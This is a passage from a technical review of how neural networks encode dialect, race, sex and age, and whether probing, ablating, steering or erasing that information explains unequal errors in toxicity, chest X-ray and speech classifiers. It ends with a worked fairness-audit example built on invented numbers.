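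For race, ablating the output-driving features cut the bias score by a third with little loss in recognition, while ablating the correlated ones increased bias. When Shan and Mueller instead selected correlated race features on the occupation task, ablating them lowered accuracy on names to 81.1% and still raised the bias score, to 1.011. The features most correlated with a group can therefore be the wrong ones to remove. The result was the reverse for education, where the model answered "Bachelor" for most occupations, including every teacher, after the output-driving features were ablated.

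Shan and Mueller conclude that recognition and stereotyping depend on partly separate mechanisms. Their evidence supports this for race in one format, but when the label came before the name or occupation, every race ablation they plotted lowered recognition and increased bias. The bias score for race would also fall if an edit made the model's labels more random, because that would bring them closer to equal shares. The high accuracy on names makes this unlikely to explain the whole drop, but the four feature sets they compared did not include a random one. In their test on sentences with pronouns, ablating output-driving features worked only slightly better than ablating correlated ones. It raised accuracy on sentences that contradict gender stereotypes from 69.6% to 79.6%, compared with 78.6% for correlated features.

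Confounding affects both ways of choosing features. A feature that correlates with dialect labels may respond to profanity, and ablating it would then change toxicity verdicts for that reason. A feature chosen for its effect on the output may be unrelated to the group. The strongest output-driving features in Gemma responded to dates, numbers, technical terms and code. Shan and Mueller interpret them as cues to formality that the model links with stereotypes about competence, but some may just help it process structured lists. Requiring a feature to pass both tests didn't solve the problem. Ablating the race features in both sets nearly doubled the bias score, to 1.784.

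### Steering chat models towards AAE

Activation steering adds a direction instead of removing one. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applied it to six chat models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Given the first half of an AAE tweet, the models tended to favour an SAE continuation over the AAE original. The researchers tried to shift this preference in three stages.

To extract the direction, the researchers took 7,000 AAE tweets from Blodgett's corpus, each with an SAE translation by Google's Gemini. At each layer, they subtracted the SAE representation from the AAE one at the last word piece of the context, averaged the differences, and scaled the result to length 1.

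To choose layers, the researchers used causal tracing, a relative of activation patching. In 1,200 sentences, they added random noise to the vectors of AAE features such as *finna*, which disrupted the model's processing of them. They then restored the original activations at one layer and position at a time and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards the AAE continuation. They kept the four layers with the largest average effect in each model. The study doesn't give the layer numbers, so we can't compare these layers with the ones where probes detect dialect best.

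They steered the classifier by adding the AAE direction at those four layers for every word piece, giving more weight to the layers where restoration had a larger effect.

With steering, the models chose the AAE continuation for 50% to 66% of AAE contexts, an increase of 18 to 24 percentage points. Their choices for SAE contexts changed by at most three points. These percentages depend heavily on where the researchers split each tweet. Moving the split to the midpoint raised the AAE share for one model, Phi-4, from 40% to 60% without any steering. On a steadier measure, based on the probabilities the models gave each continuation, steering reduced the overall preference for SAE by 7% to 21%.

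The researchers also prompted the models to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral, which is closer to what a classifier does. Before steering, the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet received the same label 51% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. Steering raised agreement by 4 to 14 percentage points. However, both versions can receive the same wrong label, and the researchers don't report whether the new labels were more often correct.

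Steering the traced layers reduced SAE preference more than steering four random layers, which achieved about 30% to 70% of that reduction. The study didn't test random directions of the same length, so some other disturbance at those layers might have had part of the effect. The AAE direction also contains everything Gemini changed in translation. In one example, Gemini replaced a censored swear word with "nonsense", so adding the direction may also add informality or profanity.

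Steering shows that a change along the direction can alter the output, but not that the model relies on that direction when nobody intervenes. Causal tracing comes closer to testing this reliance because it restores activations the model computed itself, though only after noise has disrupted the input.

### When the probe changes and the errors don't

In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tested whether steering could reduce unequal errors in speech recognition. They used Whisper and two networks trained largely on untranscribed speech, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Linear probes predicted speakers' recorded sex with F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.94, but predicted accent and age less well.

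For each pair of groups, the researchers calculated a direction from the group with more recognition errors to the group with fewer, using either the difference between the groups' averages or a probe's weights. They added this direction at one layer for clips from the first group. They then checked whether a probe at the next layer assigned the clips to the other group, and whether the word error rate fell (the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken).

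| System and direction | Clips that the probe assigns to the target group | Original word error rate | Change in points | Original gap between groups in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, male to female | 5.5% → 99.9% | 12.81% | −0.24 | 0.76 |
| HuBERT, teens to forties | 17.9% → 98.5% | 27.62% | −0.44 | 9.87 |
| HuBERT, native Spanish to native English speakers | 2.8% → 47.2% | 11.96% | −0.68 | 8.66 |
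| wav2vec 2.0, male to female | 8.1% → 99.9% | 36.76% | +0.12 | 3.55 |

In wav2vec 2.0, steering changed almost every probe prediction at the next layer, but the error rate rose slightly, which could be due to chance. By the final layer, the probe's predictions had almost returned to normal, so later layers had largely undone the edit. The largest reduction in errors came with the smallest change in probe predictions, but that result comes from only 36 clips.

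Bourrel and colleagues retested 22 settings after a wider search. Nine showed a reduction in errors whose 95% interval excluded zero, but none of the reductions reached one point. These figures may be too favourable, because the settings were chosen partly for their promising results. Probe accuracy also did not reliably predict where steering would help. Across layers, a probe's accuracy did not correlate with the benefit of steering with the difference between averages for sex in Whisper, though the correlation was 0.64 for age in HuBERT.

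A large change in probe predictions is unsurprising when the edit pushes every clip along a direction that separates the groups. The change confirms that the edit reached the next layer, but not that the system uses the direction. The small effects on errors also don't prove that these systems ignore accent or age. Adding one constant vector throughout a recording is a crude way to imitate a different pronunciation, and the direction may be confounded with recording quality or speaking rate. Bourrel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare their results with those from random directions or directions from shuffled labels.

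### From text generators to toxicity classifiers

Only some of these systems are classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues edited sentiment and occupation classifiers, and He and colleagues tested image classifiers. BERT's word prediction takes a similar form because it picks one item from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma and the six chat models generate text, even when prompted for a label, and the speech systems transcribe. None of the experiments edits dialect in a classifier trained to detect toxicity.

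The procedures, their controls, and the finding that a network can encode a property without using it at the point tested all carry over to toxicity classifiers, but the layer numbers and effect sizes do not. Tracking dialect helps a chat model trained to continue a user's text because matching the user's style improves its predictions. In a toxicity classifier, tracking dialect instead helps predict the training labels if those labels correlate with dialect.

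One test is easier in a classifier. If its last step is linear, as in Sap and colleagues' formula, the auditor can calculate the effect of a direction in the last representation without running the network again. Let a be the "toxic" row of weights minus the "harmless" row. Projecting out w changes the log-odds of "toxic" against "harmless" by

−(a·w)(w·h)

If a·w is 0, the probe's direction has no effect on the decision layer's output, however accurate the probe is. If a·w is 0.5 and w·h is 2 for an AAE tweet, removing the direction lowers the log-odds of the toxic category by 1. In a classifier with only toxic and non-toxic categories, that would take a tweet from a 50% probability of being toxic to 27%.

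The calculation doesn't cover earlier layers, where the auditor has to make the edit and run the rest of the network.

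## Whether stronger encoding goes with unequal errors

Probing a classifier takes less work than erasing or patching its activations. If classifiers that encode dialect more strongly also had larger error gaps between groups, an auditor could use the probe score alone as a warning sign. Whether this holds depends on the training data and the decision layer as well as the representation.

### What a probe score implies about the gap

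Suppose a representation h contains no information about dialect, so it has the same distribution for AAE and SAE posts. The decision layer computes its verdict from h alone, so the verdicts have the same distribution too. This follows from the data processing inequality:

I(dialect; verdict) ≤ I(dialect; h) = 0

The classifier then satisfies demographic parity, whatever weights the decision layer has. The converse does not hold, because flagging rates can also be equal when the decision layer does not use the dialect information in h.

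Demographic parity can even rule out equal errors. If a share p of a group's posts is harmful, the classifier flags a share pT + (1 − p)F of them, where T is the true positive rate and F the false positive rate. Suppose that 10% of AAE posts and 20% of SAE posts are harmful, and that T and F are the same for both dialects. Equal flagging then requires

0.1T + 0.9F = 0.2T + 0.8F

which holds only if T = F, meaning that the classifier flags harmless posts as often as harmful ones. With these proportions, removing all information about dialect would force any useful classifier to make unequal errors.

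Equal false positive rates require only that h has the same distribution in both dialects among harmless posts. On those posts, a probe's accuracy also limits the gap. If the classifier flags AAE posts more often, a probe that just guesses "AAE" for every flagged post has an accuracy of 1/2 plus half the false positive rate gap, on equal numbers of posts in each dialect. The best possible probe on h does at least as well, so

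false positive rate gap ≤ 2 × (accuracy of the best probe) − 1

If the best probe were only 55% accurate, the gap could be at most 10 points. With 90% accuracy, the gap could be anywhere from 0 to 80 points, so a high score is weak evidence about the errors. A low score limits the gap only if no better probe exists. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) gives the same caveat for representations designed to be fair.

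The guarantee also holds only for the population in which h is independent of dialect. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can ensure demographic parity for every classifier built on it and every possible population.

### Gender in an occupation classifier

Comparisons between language models give little support for a general link. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 models and found that fairness measures taken inside a model don't necessarily correlate with fairness measures taken on its tasks. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, show that a model's associations between groups and loaded words can be independent of how fairly it performs.

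*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) compared versions of one model, RoBERTa, trained on differently edited data, which limits other differences between the models. It measured encoding by compression, which is higher when a probe can learn gender from less data.

One task was to predict people's occupations from their biographies. The team trained RoBERTa on the original data and on three altered versions:

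- Scrubbing removed first names and gendered words such as "she" and "husband".
- Subsampling dropped biographies until each occupation had as many women as men.
- Oversampling reached the same balance by repeating biographies.

The gap in true positive rate between women and men was calculated for each occupation, then correlated with the share of women in that occupation. A high correlation means the classifier's errors follow the gender make-up of occupations, but it doesn't show how large the gaps are.

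Next, the team froze each version of RoBERTa and retrained only the decision layer on the original, unbalanced data. If the earlier training had removed the gender information that the classifier could exploit, this retraining shouldn't bring the bias back.

| Training data | Compression | Correlation of gaps with share of women, before → after retraining | Sum of false positive rate gaps, before → after |
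|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 0.08 → 0.073 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 → 0.81 | 0.09 → 0.068 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 → 0.70 | 0.03 → 0.08 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.06 → 0.06 |

Subsampling cut the correlation by more than half, but most of it returned after the decision layer was trained on unbalanced data. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. The subsampled model's compression was only slightly below the original model's, so a probe would have shown that the bias could return. The scrubbed model had the lowest compression and barely changed after the same training.

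However, scrubbing had lowered the correlation by only 0.06, so there was little to restore. After retraining, the subsampled and scrubbed models had almost the same correlation, although one had twice the compression of the other. The false positive rate gaps fit the compression scores somewhat better. Another measure was the difference between the true occupations of women and men who had received the same prediction. Subsampling reduced it from 9.45 to 1.22, and retraining raised it only to 1.32, so not every kind of bias came back.

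Encoding was most clearly separate from bias when the team left RoBERTa unmodified and trained only a decision layer, using the subsampled data. Compression was 10.12, the highest in the experiment, but the correlation was 0.15, the lowest. Because the decision layer was trained on balanced data, it learned to make little use of the gender information in RoBERTa.

For an auditor, the retraining test concerns what could happen if someone reused the representation. For example, a company might take the encoder from an audited toxicity classifier and train a new decision layer for another product. The original classifier keeps its own decision layer, so an audit has to measure its current errors directly.

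### Gender in pronoun resolution

The study's other task was coreference resolution, which means working out which words refer to the same person. In "The physician hired the secretary because she was busy", a biased system may link "she" to the secretary even though the physician is the busy one. The team tested the systems on pairs of sentences that either match or contradict occupational stereotypes, and calculated the difference in F1 between the two kinds. The probe had to predict an occupation's stereotypical gender from the representation of the occupation word, with the pronouns hidden. The team tested it on occupations that were not in its training data.

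| Training data | Compression | F1 difference in points, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 6.63 → 6.07 |
| Names removed | 2.07 | 7.26 → 7.42 |
| Copies with swapped genders added | 1.50 | 2.30 → 3.67 |
| Both changes | 1.54 | 2.42 → 2.86 |

Here lower compression did go with a smaller difference, before and after retraining. To compare the tasks, Orgad and colleagues fitted a straight line relating each fairness measure to compression across repeated training runs. R² is the share of the variation in the fairness measure that the line explains.

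| Fairness measure | R² for occupation, before → after | R² for coreference, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in F1 | – | 0.82 → 0.71 |
| Sum of true positive rate gaps | 0.05 → 0.45 | 0.82 → 0.75 |
| Sum of false positive rate gaps | 0.35 → 0.05 | 0.84 → 0.77 |
| Correlation of true positive rate gaps with share of women | 0.05 → 0.30 | 0.22 → 0.01 |

Compression explained 5% of the variation in true positive rate gaps for the occupation classifiers as trained, and 82% for coreference. The difference may be partly due to what each probe predicted. A biography usually states the person's gender outright, and a classifier can encode this without linking it to any occupation. The coreference probe measured the link between occupations and gender, the stereotype that causes the errors.

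The high R² values for coreference also rest on only four training sets, which form two clusters, with and without the gender-swapped copies. A line between two clusters can fit well even if compression and bias are unrelated within each. Compression still did better than a measure based on word associations, which explained at most 8% of the variation in any fairness measure for occupation. Orgad and colleagues recommend compression as an indicator of gender bias, but their results support this much better for coreference than for occupation.

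### Race in chest X-rays

Medical image classifiers allow more extensive tests, partly because hospitals record patients' race, sex and age. These labels don't come from the images, whereas Blodgett's dialect labels come partly from the words of the tweets.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, a task that radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from other hospitals. Known differences between patients did not explain this accuracy. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a model combining age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race was harder to predict from heart ultrasound, and that the predictions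 seemed to rely on known confounders.

Gichoya and colleagues suggest that medical AI systems appear to use race to produce different outcomes, but their experiments don't test this. They trained networks to recognise race and took their evidence of unequal diagnoses from earlier studies.

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) probed networks trained to detect disease. On X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, a probe distinguished Black patients from others with an AUC of 0.78. But the AUC was 0.79 for a network trained only on white patients, 0.78 for one trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 for one with random weights. The score is therefore weak evidence about what the network learned from disease training. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary,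 but not sufficient, for showing that a classifier uses race.

They also trained a network with extra decision layers for race and sex, which made it encode both much more strongly. It detected disease about as well as the network without those layers. The gaps below are between white and Black patients, calculated from the rates they report. "No finding" means that the classifier judges the patient healthy, so a false positive is a missed illness.

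| Hospital data and verdict | Error measure | Gap without extra layers (points) | Gap with extra layers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, fluid around the lungs | True positive rate | 5 | 12 |
| MIMIC-CXR, no finding | False positive rate | 6 | 9 |
| CheXpert, fluid around the lungs | True positive rate | 6 | 8 |
| CheXpert, no finding | False positive rate | 3 | 2 |

Three of the four gaps grew, but only the first grew by much more than the uncertainty in the rates. Overall accuracy can therefore stay almost the same while performance shifts between groups. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the original disease classifiers used race, though they caution that their methods could miss weak effects.

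Some of the gap came from the makeup of the test set rather than the network's representations. When the team resampled the test patients so that the racial groups matched in size, age and frequency of disease, the "no finding" gap on CheXpert disappeared. A dialect auditor faces a similar problem if one group's harmful posts are more blatant than the other's, because even a classifier that ignores dialect would catch a larger share of that group's harmful posts.

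### Thousands of classifiers, several hospitals

The strongest evidence that encoding and unequal errors go together comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a dataset of X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the diagnosis, the training method and its settings. They then froze each network, trained a logistic regression probe on its last hidden layer, and compared the probe's AUC with the gap in missed diagnoses between groups.

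| Diagnosis and attribute | Correlation between probe AUC and gap |
|---|---|
| No finding, age | 0.82 |
| No finding, sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart, age | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs, race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung, sex | 0.59 |

Squaring these correlations gives R² values of 0.35 to 0.67, which fall between most of Orgad and colleagues' results for occupation and those for coreference. A correlation across networks doesn't show that encoding causes the gap, because the training method can affect both the probe score and the errors. Some of the methods removed group information, and others rebalanced the data.

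They also tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks with a small gap between groups in Boston did not always have a small gap elsewhere. The correlation between the Boston gap and the gap elsewhere was 0.98 for age groups in diagnosing fluid around the lungs, but −0.50 for groups defined by both sex and race in diagnosing collapsed lung. It was negative in 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute.

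Yang and colleagues then asked how a hospital with only the Boston data should choose a network. On average across 42 combinations of outside data, diagnosis and attribute, the network that encoded the least about the attribute had smaller gaps at other hospitals than the network with the smallest gap in Boston. This may be because a classifier can have equal error rates in one population when two biases happen to cancel out, and they may not cancel where patients differ. Yang and colleagues appear to have treated 1,000 resamplings of the results as independent evidence, so their reported p-value, below 10⁻⁹⁰, overstates the certainty. Still, the result gives auditors a reason to run a probe even when a classifier's current errors are equal.

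### Changing how much a classifier encodes

To test whether encoding causes the gap, researchers have to change the encoding. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) did this for age in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They gave an X-ray classifier a second decision layer that predicted the patient's age, and varied how strongly that layer influenced the layers below it during training. Positive settings trained the lower layers to encode age more strongly, and negative settings less strongly. They trained 125 classifiers for each dataset, using 25 settings with five random starts each.

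The researchers measured encoding by a probe's average error in predicting age, so a lower error means stronger encoding. They measured unfairness by how steeply the true and false positive rates changed with age. The experiment used three versions of the training data for detecting fluid around the lungs. In the original, patients with the condition were on average about three years older than those without it. The researchers dropped patients to make a biased version with an 11-year difference and a balanced one in which the ages roughly matched.

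| Training data | Rank correlation between the probe's error and unfairness |
|---|---|
| Original | −0.22 |
| Biased | −0.67 |
| Balanced | 0.12 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means that classifiers encoding more about age were less fair. The correlation was strong when age helped to predict the disease label in training, and absent when it didn't. The researchers also compared classifiers that encoded age about equally well, with a probe error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of patients' age in those trained on balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on biased data.

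Brown and colleagues also tested a skin disease classifier. Acne patients in its training data were 18.6 years younger than other patients on average, the network encoded age strongly, and it missed acne more often in older people. Changing how strongly it encoded age had no systematic effect on this gap, although all the signs had suggested that it was using age as a shortcut. The researchers suggest other possible causes, such as acne looking different or being labeled less reliably in older people.

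An auditor could adapt this method to toxicity by training several classifiers with a dialect decision layer and varying that layer's influence. Each setting produces a new classifier, though, so the test describes the training setup and doesn't show how the deployed classifier classifies text.

### Encoding, use and gaps in the same network

In the most recent of these studies, *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured all three quantities in the same networks. They trained linear classifiers to detect ten conditions from the representations of frozen general-purpose image networks. They then removed the part of the representation from which a linear model could predict an attribute, retrained the disease classifiers, and recorded the fall in AUC.

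| Attribute | AUC of probe | Fall in disease AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The attribute that probes predicted best had the least effect on the diagnoses. The strength of an attribute's association with a condition in the patient records was a much better guide to its effect, accounting for about half of the variation in the falls. For dialect, this would mean checking how strongly the training labels correlate with AAE before relying on the probe score.

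Disease AUC differed by 0.069 on average between the racial groups with the highest and lowest values. In the six networks tested for this, removing information about race narrowed the gap only from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing information about heart failure and another heart condition widened it to 0.079, because losing useful medical information harmed diagnosis more for some groups than for others.

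Despite these figures, race may still contribute to the gap. A nonlinear probe still predicted race with an AUC of 0.91 after the removal, though the linear disease classifiers couldn't have used that information in the same way. The gap is also partly noise, because comparing the highest and lowest of four groups exaggerates differences when some groups are small. Averaged over all conditions, each group's AUC was between 0.752 and 0.767.

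*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found consistent demographic bias in CheXzero's diagnoses and stronger encoding of patients' demographics than radiologists could match. Kim and colleagues later examined the same network too. When they removed the linear race signal, disease AUC fell by 0.0013, while the gap between racial groups was 0.059. The signal therefore contributes little to CheXzero's diagnoses, even though the network encodes race and performs unequally across racial groups.

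### Training a classifier to recognise dialect

Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, expected that teaching a classifier to recognise AAE would make it fairer. They reasoned that it could then learn that "We was at some random-ass bar" need not be lewd. If they are right, encoding dialect does not always make errors more unequal.

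They used about 45,000 online posts labelled for five aspects of biased language, including offensiveness and lewdness. The posts had no dialect labels, so the researchers trained a separate model on Blodgett's tweets to supply them. They then trained a DeBERTa network with one decision layer for each aspect and, in some versions, another for dialect. All the decision layers shared the same representations. These are the results for offensiveness:

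| What the network learned to predict | False positive rate, other posts | False positive rate, AAE posts | False positive rate gap (points) | True positive rate gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 19.0% | 37.2% | 18.2 | 2.5 |
| Offensiveness and dialect | 19.3% | 35.4% | 16.1 | 4.7 |
| All five aspects | 18.1% | 33.1% | 15.0 | 3.8 |
| All five aspects and dialect | 18.9% | 35.3% | 16.4 | 3.9 |

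Adding dialect to the single-task classifier reduced the false positive rate gap by 2.1 points, mainly because the classifier wrongly flagged fewer AAE posts. It also caught more of the offensive AAE posts, which it already caught more often than other offensive posts, so the true positive rate gap grew. Adding dialect to the network that already learned all five aspects widened the false positive rate gap. Results also varied by aspect. For lewdness, adding dialect to the single-task classifier widened the difference in F1 between AAE and other posts from 1.9 to 3.3 points, while adding it to the five-aspect network narrowed it from 3.0 to 1.9.

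The study therefore shows that training a classifier to recognise dialect needn't make it less fair, and sometimes makes it fairer. It doesn't show that classifiers become fairer as they gain more dialect information. The smallest gap in false positive rates came from learning the five aspects without dialect, so some of the benefit may come from having extra training tasks. The researchers compared error rates and not probe scores, so it is reasonable to assume that the training strengthened the encoding of dialect, but they didn't measure this. The dialect labels are also uncertain, since the model that supplied them had an F1 of 0.78 on a balanced test.

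### How more encoding can mean a smaller gap

Dialect information can reduce errors when the same word means different things in different dialects. In an invented example, AAE speakers use one swear word in harmless posts and two in hostile posts, while SAE speakers use none in harmless posts and one in hostile posts. All four kinds of post are equally common. A classifier that flags any post with a swear word wrongly flags every harmless AAE post. A classifier that first subtracts 1 from the swear word count of AAE posts makes no errors.

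| Post | Swear words | Verdict from the count alone | Count after adjusting for dialect | Verdict after adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, AAE | 1 | Flagged | 0 | Not flagged |
| Hostile, AAE | 2 | Flagged | 1 | Flagged |
| Harmless, SAE | 0 | Not flagged | 0 | Not flagged |
| Hostile, SAE | 1 | Flagged | 1 | Flagged |

The classifier that only counts swear words flags every harmless AAE post and no harmless SAE post, a gap of 100 percentage points. Raising its threshold to two would remove the gap, but the classifier would then miss every hostile SAE post. The classifier that adjusts for dialect makes no mistakes. A probe can predict dialect from the swear word count alone with at most 75% accuracy, but with 100% accuracy if it also has the dialect number. The classifier that leaks more information about dialect is therefore the fairer one, and erasing its dialect number would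 bring back the 100-point gap.

The adjustment depends on correct training labels. If annotators had marked the harmless AAE posts as hostile, flagging every post with a swear word would match the labels perfectly, and training would not push the classifier to adjust for dialect. Spliethöver and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may have mistaken AAE for offensive language, as the crowdworkers in Sap and colleagues' experiment seem to have done. Such mistakes would limit what a classifier could learn from recognising the dialect and distort the error rates used to judge whether it had become fairer.

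## How probe results enter a fairness audit

An auditor can't tell from a probe score whether a classifier makes unequal errors. An audit should therefore start with the errors and use probes to look for their cause:

1. Measure the error gaps between dialects in the classifier's outputs.
2. Probe each layer for dialect, with controls for content.
3. Edit the dialect information in the layers where the probes detect it.
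4. Measure the error gaps again. If they shrink, and random edits don't shrink them, the classifier's use of dialect contributes to the gaps.

The results suggest a repair. The auditor then repeats the audit on the repaired classifier with new posts.

### A worked example

Suppose a platform wants to audit a toxicity classifier with 12 layers and a linear decision layer. All the numbers in this example are invented. AAE speakers have judged which of the AAE posts are harmful, so the auditor doesn't depend on the labels used in training. The auditor splits the posts into two groups with no authors in common, and uses one group to train the probes and choose the layers, and the other only for measurement. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* likewise uses separate sets of tweets to choose layers, extract the dialect direction, set the steering strength and test the result.

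At the platform's usual threshold, the classifier makes these errors:

| Dialect | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AAE | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| SAE | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |

The gap in false positive rates is 16 points, with a 95% interval of 13 to 19. On 500 matched pairs of harmless posts, the classifier flags 18% of the AAE versions and 8% of the SAE versions, a 10-point gap that differences in topic can't explain.

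The auditor then probes the layers, first with ordinary posts and then with equal numbers of AAE and SAE posts on each topic.

| Layer | Probe AUC, ordinary posts | Probe AUC, topic-balanced posts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Balancing lowers every score, so the probes on ordinary posts relied partly on topic. The balanced scores are still well above 0.54, which even the best of the 12 layers rarely exceeds when the dialect labels are shuffled. To check that the probe detects AAE rather than any non-standard writing, the auditor applies the layer 12 probe to SAE posts with random typing errors. The probe labels 29% of these posts AAE, compared with 26% without the errors, so typing errors account for little of its success.

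Next, the auditor erases dialect by making the two dialects' average representations equal, separately for harmless and harmful posts so that hostility isn't erased too. The auditor also freezes the encoder (all the layers below the decision layer), trains a new decision layer on reliable labels, and sets its threshold so that it wrongly flags 8% of harmless AAE posts, the current rate for SAE. The share of harmful AAE posts it then catches shows how well the encoder separates harmful from harmless AAE posts.

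The results could follow either of two patterns:

| Measurement | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate gap, no edit | 16 points | 16 points |
| Gap after erasing dialect at layer 9 | 10 points | 16 points |
| Gap after erasing dialect at layer 12 | 3 points | 15 points |
| Gap after erasing a random direction at layer 12 | 16 points | 16 points |
| Harmful AAE posts caught by the new decision layer | 78% | 55% |

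In pattern A, erasing dialect at layer 12 cuts the false positive rate for AAE from 24% to 12% and raises the rate for SAE from 8% to 9%. The classifier uses dialect, and its encoder separates harmful from harmless AAE posts nearly as well as SAE posts. The auditor therefore looks for why the decision layer learned to use dialect. AAE speakers review 300 AAE training posts labelled toxic and judge 90 of them (30%) harmless. A similar review of SAE posts finds 15 of 300 (5%) harmless. The platform should relabel the AAE posts and retrain the decision layer.

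If the reviewers had rejected 5% of the labels in both dialects, wrong labels would not explain the result. A more likely cause would be a larger share of toxic posts in the AAE training data than in the SAE data. The platform could then keep the labels and retrain the decision layer on data with the same share of toxic posts in each dialect.

In pattern B, harmless posts in the two dialects get the same average score after the edit, but the AAE scores vary more, so more of them cross the threshold. The new decision layer catches only 55% of harmful AAE posts. The encoder doesn't represent these posts well enough. Relabelling them for the decision layer alone won't fix that, so the platform has to change the encoder, for example by training it further on AAE text with reliable labels.

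The auditor repeats the measurements on new posts after each repair:

| Measurement | Original | Pattern A, relabelled data and new decision layer | Pattern B, retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, AAE | 24% | 11% | 12% |
| False positive rate, SAE | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| True positive rate, AAE | 80% | 81% | 78% |
| True positive rate, SAE | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Gap on matched pairs | 10 points | 2 points | 3 points |
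| Probe AUC at layer 12 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Both repairs work, although neither lowers the probe score. In pattern A, the encoder hasn't changed, so the bias could return if someone trained another decision layer on the old labels, as it did in Orgad and colleagues' retraining test. In pattern B, the retrained encoder represents AAE posts better and also makes their dialect easier to detect. An auditor whose goal was a lower probe score would have rejected this repair.

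### What probing adds to output tests

Output tests found the gap in the example and showed that the repairs worked. The probes and edits helped identify which part of the classifier to repair.

Auditors can also use probes to find new test inputs. Elazar and Goldberg trained ten probes on tweet classifiers that were supposed to hide race, and listed tweets that at least nine of them classified correctly by race. These tweets include "Naw im cool" and "Going over Bae house". Both are harmless and contain clear signs of dialect, so similar posts would be a good way to test a toxicity classifier for false positives.

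Analyzing individual features can narrow the search further. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* sorted AAE sentences by grammatical feature and measured how strongly six chat models preferred SAE continuations. Sentence patterns, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody", triggered the strongest preference. The study adapted its list of features from Harris and colleagues, whose sample had too few such patterns to properly test their effect on toxicity classifiers. An auditor therefore has good reason to collect several hundred harmless posts with double negatives.

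The same study describes a check for matched pairs translated by a language model. It translates each AAE text into SAE and back into AAE, then compares the AAE and SAE labels only if the original and back-translated AAE texts receive the same label and native speakers find the back-translation natural. This removes many cases in which a change of meaning, rather than dialect, altered the label. For Gemma 3, the AAE and SAE sentiment labels agreed in 84.9% of all pairs and 86.6% of the pairs that passed the check. Translation errors therefore explain little of the disagreement, though the second figure has a margin of error of about three points.

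### Checking that a repair removed the information

Some repairs aim to remove dialect from the encoder altogether. The most common is adversarial training, which produced Elazar and Goldberg's "guarded" classifiers. While a second network, the adversary, tries to predict the protected attribute, the encoder learns to minimise

loss on the main task − λ × loss of the adversary

so it benefits when the adversary does badly, and λ sets how much that counts. If the adversary's accuracy falls to 50%, the information may seem to be gone.

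After adversarial training, Elazar and Goldberg tested this by freezing the encoder and training a new probe of the same design as the adversary. The table shows how far each network's accuracy was from 50%.

| Main task and attribute | Probe, no adversarial training (points) | Adversary (points) | New probe after adversarial training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 14.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
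| Mention, race | 21.5 | 3.9 | 13.1 |
| Mention, gender | 10.1 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Mention, age | 9.4 | 0.4 | 7.3 |

The adversary was close to chance, but new probes predicted race with 56.0% and 63.1% accuracy, plausibly because a new probe learns from a fixed encoder, while the adversary trains against one that keeps changing. Adversarial training had removed some of the information about race and little of the information about gender or age. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy for race on the sentiment task was 59.7%, up from 56.0%.

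Elazar and Goldberg also tried stronger adversaries. Using a larger adversary did not help remove race information from the sentiment classifier. Using five adversaries at once, as in the "guarded" classifier, lowered the new probe's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the classifier could no longer learn its main task. When race and sentiment were linked in the training data, the probe still reached 58.6% accuracy with five adversaries.

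To claim that a signal has been removed, an auditor therefore needs a newly trained probe, and preferably new data. Barrett and colleagues found that the gender and age information left after adversarial training was mostly undetectable in other samples.

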